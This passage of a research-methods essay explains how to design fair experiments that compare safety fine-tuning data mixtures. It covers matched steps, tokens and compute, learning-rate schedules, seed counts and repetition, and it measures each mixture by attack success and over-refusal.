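| Separate runs | 100 + 200 + 400 = 700 | 10,500 |
| Branches with 20% decays | 320 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 460 | 6,900 |

Branching saves 34% of the computation here. It saved about half in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al.), which also took three lengths from each main run but spaced them more closely.

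The decay length can also be the same in every branch. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* used 100,000-step decays in every branch for the first phase of training. In the example, a fixed decay of 20 steps would make the final decay phase identical at all three lengths and reduce the total to 6,600 steps, but 20 steps may be too few for a 400-step run to settle.

The constant rate should usually be lower than the peak of a cosine schedule. Hägele and colleagues used half the cosine peak in this experiment, and *IMU-1* used 55%. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge tested a constant rate with no decay. It gave a higher loss than cosine in all six comparisons at the usual learning rate, and training became unstable at three times that rate.

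They also found a good reason to finish the learning-rate decay before testing behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs on one task with and without decay. The validation losses were almost the same, but accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was 0.39 with decay and 0.15 without. This was a single pair of runs, but safety metrics could easily be just as sensitive.

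The undecayed models may be enough for rough screening. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared warm-up lengths across 128 branches and found that decay mostly preserved the ranking. It is still unknown whether decay also preserves the ranking of safety mixtures.

Branching can also turn someone else's training run into a control. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a modified version of the public model OLMo-2-1B for 90,000 steps on the original schedule, then decayed the learning rate to zero. For a fair comparison, it continued training the original model from its step-90,000 checkpoint with the same decay.

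Branches from the same main run share their early training, so their results are not independent. Five main runs with three branches each count as five seeds, not fifteen, and the regression should include a separate term for each main run.

### Tuning each arm and comparing whole curves

A single learning rate may favour one mixture even when both are trained for the same number of steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version produced the better model at one learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. Developers normally tune their settings to their data, so the researchers argue that comparisons should test each dataset with settings tuned to it.

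A proposed alternative that takes less compute is to train every arm at a tiny learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the resulting rankings correlated above 0.95 with those of tuned models about eight times as large. But these rankings were based on pretraining loss, whereas a safety ablation measures behaviour. At a tiny learning rate a model may not learn to refuse at all, so this shortcut is unlikely to transfer.

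The best learning rate may not vary much between fine-tuning datasets. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* estimated that it differed across four datasets by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA and about 2 for full fine-tuning. Using one LoRA rate for all four datasets barely raised the loss. Refusals may be more sensitive to the learning rate than the loss is, since the rate strongly affected attack success in the experiments on benign fine-tuning.

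To tune each arm separately, the developer could train every mixture with the same four learning rates at the same three lengths. This gives 12 models per mixture, each a point on a plot of attack success against over-refusal. A mixture's trade-off curve consists of the points that no other point for that mixture beats on both measures. The developer can compare the mixtures' over-refusal at equal attack success, for example at 5%. If one curve is lower everywhere, that mixture is better for any developer, but if the curves cross, the better mixture depends on how much attack success the developer will accept.

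Curves help because changing the mixture often reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data in the *DataRx* experiments and found that lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal. Suppose mixture A gives 5% attack success and 20% over-refusal, while mixture B gives 8% and 12%, so neither is clearly better. If a shorter run on A also gives 8% and 12%, the difference between A and B may be due more to training length than to the data.

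Picking the best of many models makes each curve look slightly too good, so the final scores should come from new test prompts. For example, *The Safety Operator* (2026), on a method for adjusting how models express safety instructions, selected ten checkpoints whose over-refusal had risen by no more than 1.5 points on one set of prompts. On a held-out set, over-refusal rose by 1.05 to 1.89 points, so at least one checkpoint exceeded the limit. The reductions in attack success persisted, with the largest at 4.68 points.

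Each mixture also needs the same amount of hyperparameter tuning. *Chasing Random* (2024), a study of methods for selecting instruction data, acknowledges that some of these methods' gains over training on the full dataset may exist because nobody had tuned the hyperparameters for the full-data model.

### Matching tokens

Arms with equal numbers of examples can still differ in the amount of text, and matching their token counts removes that difference. *DataEvolver* (2026), which describes a system that improves training data automatically, first compares raw and improved data with the same number of examples. It then repeats the comparison with the raw data cut so that both sets have 1.5 million tokens. The model trained on improved data still scored higher on an instruction-following test (52.1 against 39.3), so the amount of text can't explain the gain.

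Datasets matched on tokens usually get different numbers of training steps. *EmbGen* (2026) gave each dataset the same token budget but filled every batch with 32 examples, so datasets with shorter examples got more steps. For example, 5 million tokens make about 1,560 steps if the examples average 100 tokens, but about 390 if they average 400. Packing several examples into sequences of a fixed length would match both tokens and steps, though the number of examples per step would then vary. *EmbGen* avoided packing to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

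The count should include only tokens that contribute to the loss. In one mixture in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), maths made up half of the sampled tokens but 43.58% of those that remained after the software excluded some from the loss. Safety fine-tuning usually excludes the request from the loss, which has a similar effect because a long jailbreak prompt may have a one-line refusal as its target.

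### Matching compute

Researchers comparing data-selection methods also have to decide whether to count the compute used for selection. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to find out how much this matters. With equal training budgets, the most sophisticated method, LESS, consistently did best, but it takes a lot of compute because it calculates a gradient for every candidate example.

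When Yin and Rush counted data selection as part of the compute budget, simple word matching and text similarity did better than compute-intensive methods for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. The compute-intensive methods became worthwhile for the 70-billion-parameter model, when a 7-billion-parameter model selected the data. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model has to be about ten times the size of the selecting model for gradient methods to be worth the compute, and about five times for perplexity methods.

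Selecting data can take as much compute as training on it. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, while a forward pass alone takes about 2. Two epochs of training therefore take about 12 operations per weight for each selected token, while scoring takes about 2 for each token in the pool. If the same model does both, scoring a pool six times as large as the selected set takes about as much compute as the training.

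*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) reports both costs and uses five seeds. The first three rows below use the same training recipe and number of examples, so they differ only in how the researchers chose the data.

| Training data | GPU-hours, including selection | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, paper's own method | 16.58 | 0.694 |
| 1,000 examples, LESS | 70.58 | 0.548 |
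| 1,000 examples, stratified sampling | 0.58 | 0.666 |
| All 50,000 examples | 29.17 | 0.548 |

Stratified sampling, which draws a set number of examples from each category, came close to the best score with a tiny fraction of the compute. The full-data result is harder to compare. Training on the full data took 50 times as many GPU-hours as training on 1,000 examples, so it probably ran for the same number of epochs and about 50 times as many steps. Models trained on the smaller sets might have scored higher partly because they trained for fewer steps.

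Total compute matters to a developer choosing a method. Equal steps and tokens matter more for the narrower question of whether composition changes behaviour, because the compute spent selecting data does not itself change the model's weights.

### Matching capability

Researchers can also compare the safety of models trained on different mixtures once the models are equally useful. This fits the argument of Vishnubhotla and colleagues that safety results need capability as context. The developer trains models on each mixture at several lengths, finds the length at which each mixture produces a set score on an instruction-following test, and compares safety at those lengths.

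Stopping each arm when it reaches a set level of usefulness doesn't isolate composition, because the mixture affects how quickly the model becomes useful. An arm with plenty of harmless data may reach the target early and stop after seeing few refusal examples. Its shorter training would then help or hurt it in the comparison. Some arms may never reach the target, and a chat model may start above it.

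Validation loss is a poor substitute for a capability test here. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the final loss depended mostly on how many tokens the dataset's answers contained, so losses weren't comparable across datasets. The models should also come from finished runs or branches, since mid-run checkpoints would reintroduce schedule differences.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

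All these designs need repeated runs. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference that the researcher wants to detect, the usual normal approximation gives

seeds per arm = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. With σ = 4 points and Δ = 5 points, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 × 4 / 5)² ≈ 10 seeds per arm. If σ has to be estimated from the same runs, each arm needs one or two more seeds.

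With the five seeds in the worked plan, the smallest detectable difference between mixtures at one run length is about 7 points, and with three seeds it is about 9. An interaction, where the gap between two mixtures changes with run length, is harder to detect. To detect a 5-point change in that gap between two run lengths, the developer needs about 20 seeds for each combination of mixture and run length.

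Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, show what can happen without this check. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, and accuracy was not improving. They spent several weeks building five more training sets before repeating one run with different seeds. Three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. By the same formula, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, at 90% power would have required about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40, both beyond their budget.

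Estimating σ doesn't require repeating every arm. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeated the runs for five tokenizers and pooled the variation. A safety team could do the same with two or three mixtures, as long as the noise is similar across them.

But the estimate shouldn't come from a different experiment. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, detecting the same difference took five seeds with 460 hours of speech and one with 960 hours. The paper bases those figures on only six seeds and describes them as accurate to an order of magnitude.

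Using the same seeds in every arm may reduce the number of runs needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to measure how much the difference between two arms varies. If that difference has a standard deviation s, the number of seeds needed is ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / Δ)². When the arms vary independently, s is 5.7 in the example and the formula still gives 10. If good seeds for one mixture tend to be good for the other, s is smaller and fewer runs are enough. Arms with different data train on different batches, so I wouldn't count on needing many fewer runs.

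### When matched runs repeat small datasets too often

In the 200-step design, the refusals repeat more often in the arms where their share is larger, so a difference between arms could come from memorization. The developer can hold the number of passes at four by using fewer distinct refusals where their share is lower:

| Harmless share | Distinct refusals | Distinct harmless examples | Passes | Steps |
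|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,600 | 0 | 4 | 200 |
| 50% | 800 | 800 | 4 | 200 |
| 75% | 400 | 1,200 | 4 | 200 |

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, used this kind of subsampling in pretraining to predict the best mix of scarce, high-quality text and web text from runs one-sixteenth as long. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, the predicted share of web text was off by 0.85 when they ignored repetition and by only 0.10 when they matched it. But for the smallest model, with 30 million weights, matching increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55.

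Subsampling removes a difference in how often examples repeat but introduces one in how varied they are, and it's hard to know in advance which matters more. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition beat fresh data at the same number of updates, but in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fresh data lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons. The safest approach is to run the main comparison both ways, once with all the refusals and once with equal passes. If the same mixture wins both times, repetition probably doesn't explain its advantage.

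### Whether grids cost too much

Searching for the best mixture of many sources can take a lot of compute. *FastMix* (2026) proposes a faster search and considers fine-tuning data from eight domains. Two of the existing methods it compares normally train hundreds of small models, but *FastMix* limited each to 64 because of limited compute.

A safety ablation usually has two or three components and tests one explanation, so it needs far fewer runs. The worked plan's 10,500 steps process 336,000 examples, about as many as four arms of the 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues. Evaluation may require more resources than training, because all 45 finished models must be tested for both attack success and over-refusal, and branching doesn't reduce that testing.

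A predictor fitted to a few well-chosen runs can also replace a full grid. Li and colleagues trained one model on equal amounts of three kinds of data, then 12 more, each with the amount of one kind changed to a third, a half, two times or three times the original. From these 13 runs, they predicted mixtures whose loss in each domain averaged 0.66% above the best from a grid search. Their method predicts loss, though, and over-refusal may not change as smoothly.

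### The cheapest adequate control

A small lab that has already run a fixed-epoch ablation can usually separate composition from training length by adding one arm. If the claim concerns contrastive data or another special ingredient, the added arm should be the filler arm, which takes 300 steps per seed in the example. Three seeds are enough to detect effects as large as the 35-point drop in over-refusal that Gupta and colleagues reported, but a 5-point effect needs about ten seeds in each of the filler and contrastive arms.

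If the claim concerns the amount of ordinary harmless data, no more neutral data is available as filler, so the laboratory can instead retrain the larger mixture for only as many steps as the smaller one, with a complete learning-rate schedule of that length. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) uses this control to compare small models trained on the BabyLM and Britannica text collections. The BabyLM models had originally trained for longer, but with their steps capped they still scored 5.5 to 7.5 points higher on a grammar test in all four kinds of model. The Britannica models were better at keeping track of objects in a story in three of the four. Longer training therefore can't explain the grammar result, although the control used only one seed and the collections still differed in how much distinct text they contained.

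Good records cost almost nothing and let readers check for confounds themselves. For *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), the researchers recorded the exact training examples and token count of every run, listed its steps and loss, and labelled the runs that they had matched by steps. For each arm of a safety ablation, a paper should report:

- the number of distinct examples of each component, its exposures, and its share of both the examples and the tokens that count towards the loss
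- the number of steps, the number of examples per step and the number of epochs
- the peak learning rate, warm-up, shape of the decay and final learning rate, and how many settings the researchers tried
- the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the step at which the chosen one was saved
- the attack success and over-refusal of every seed, with the number of test prompts
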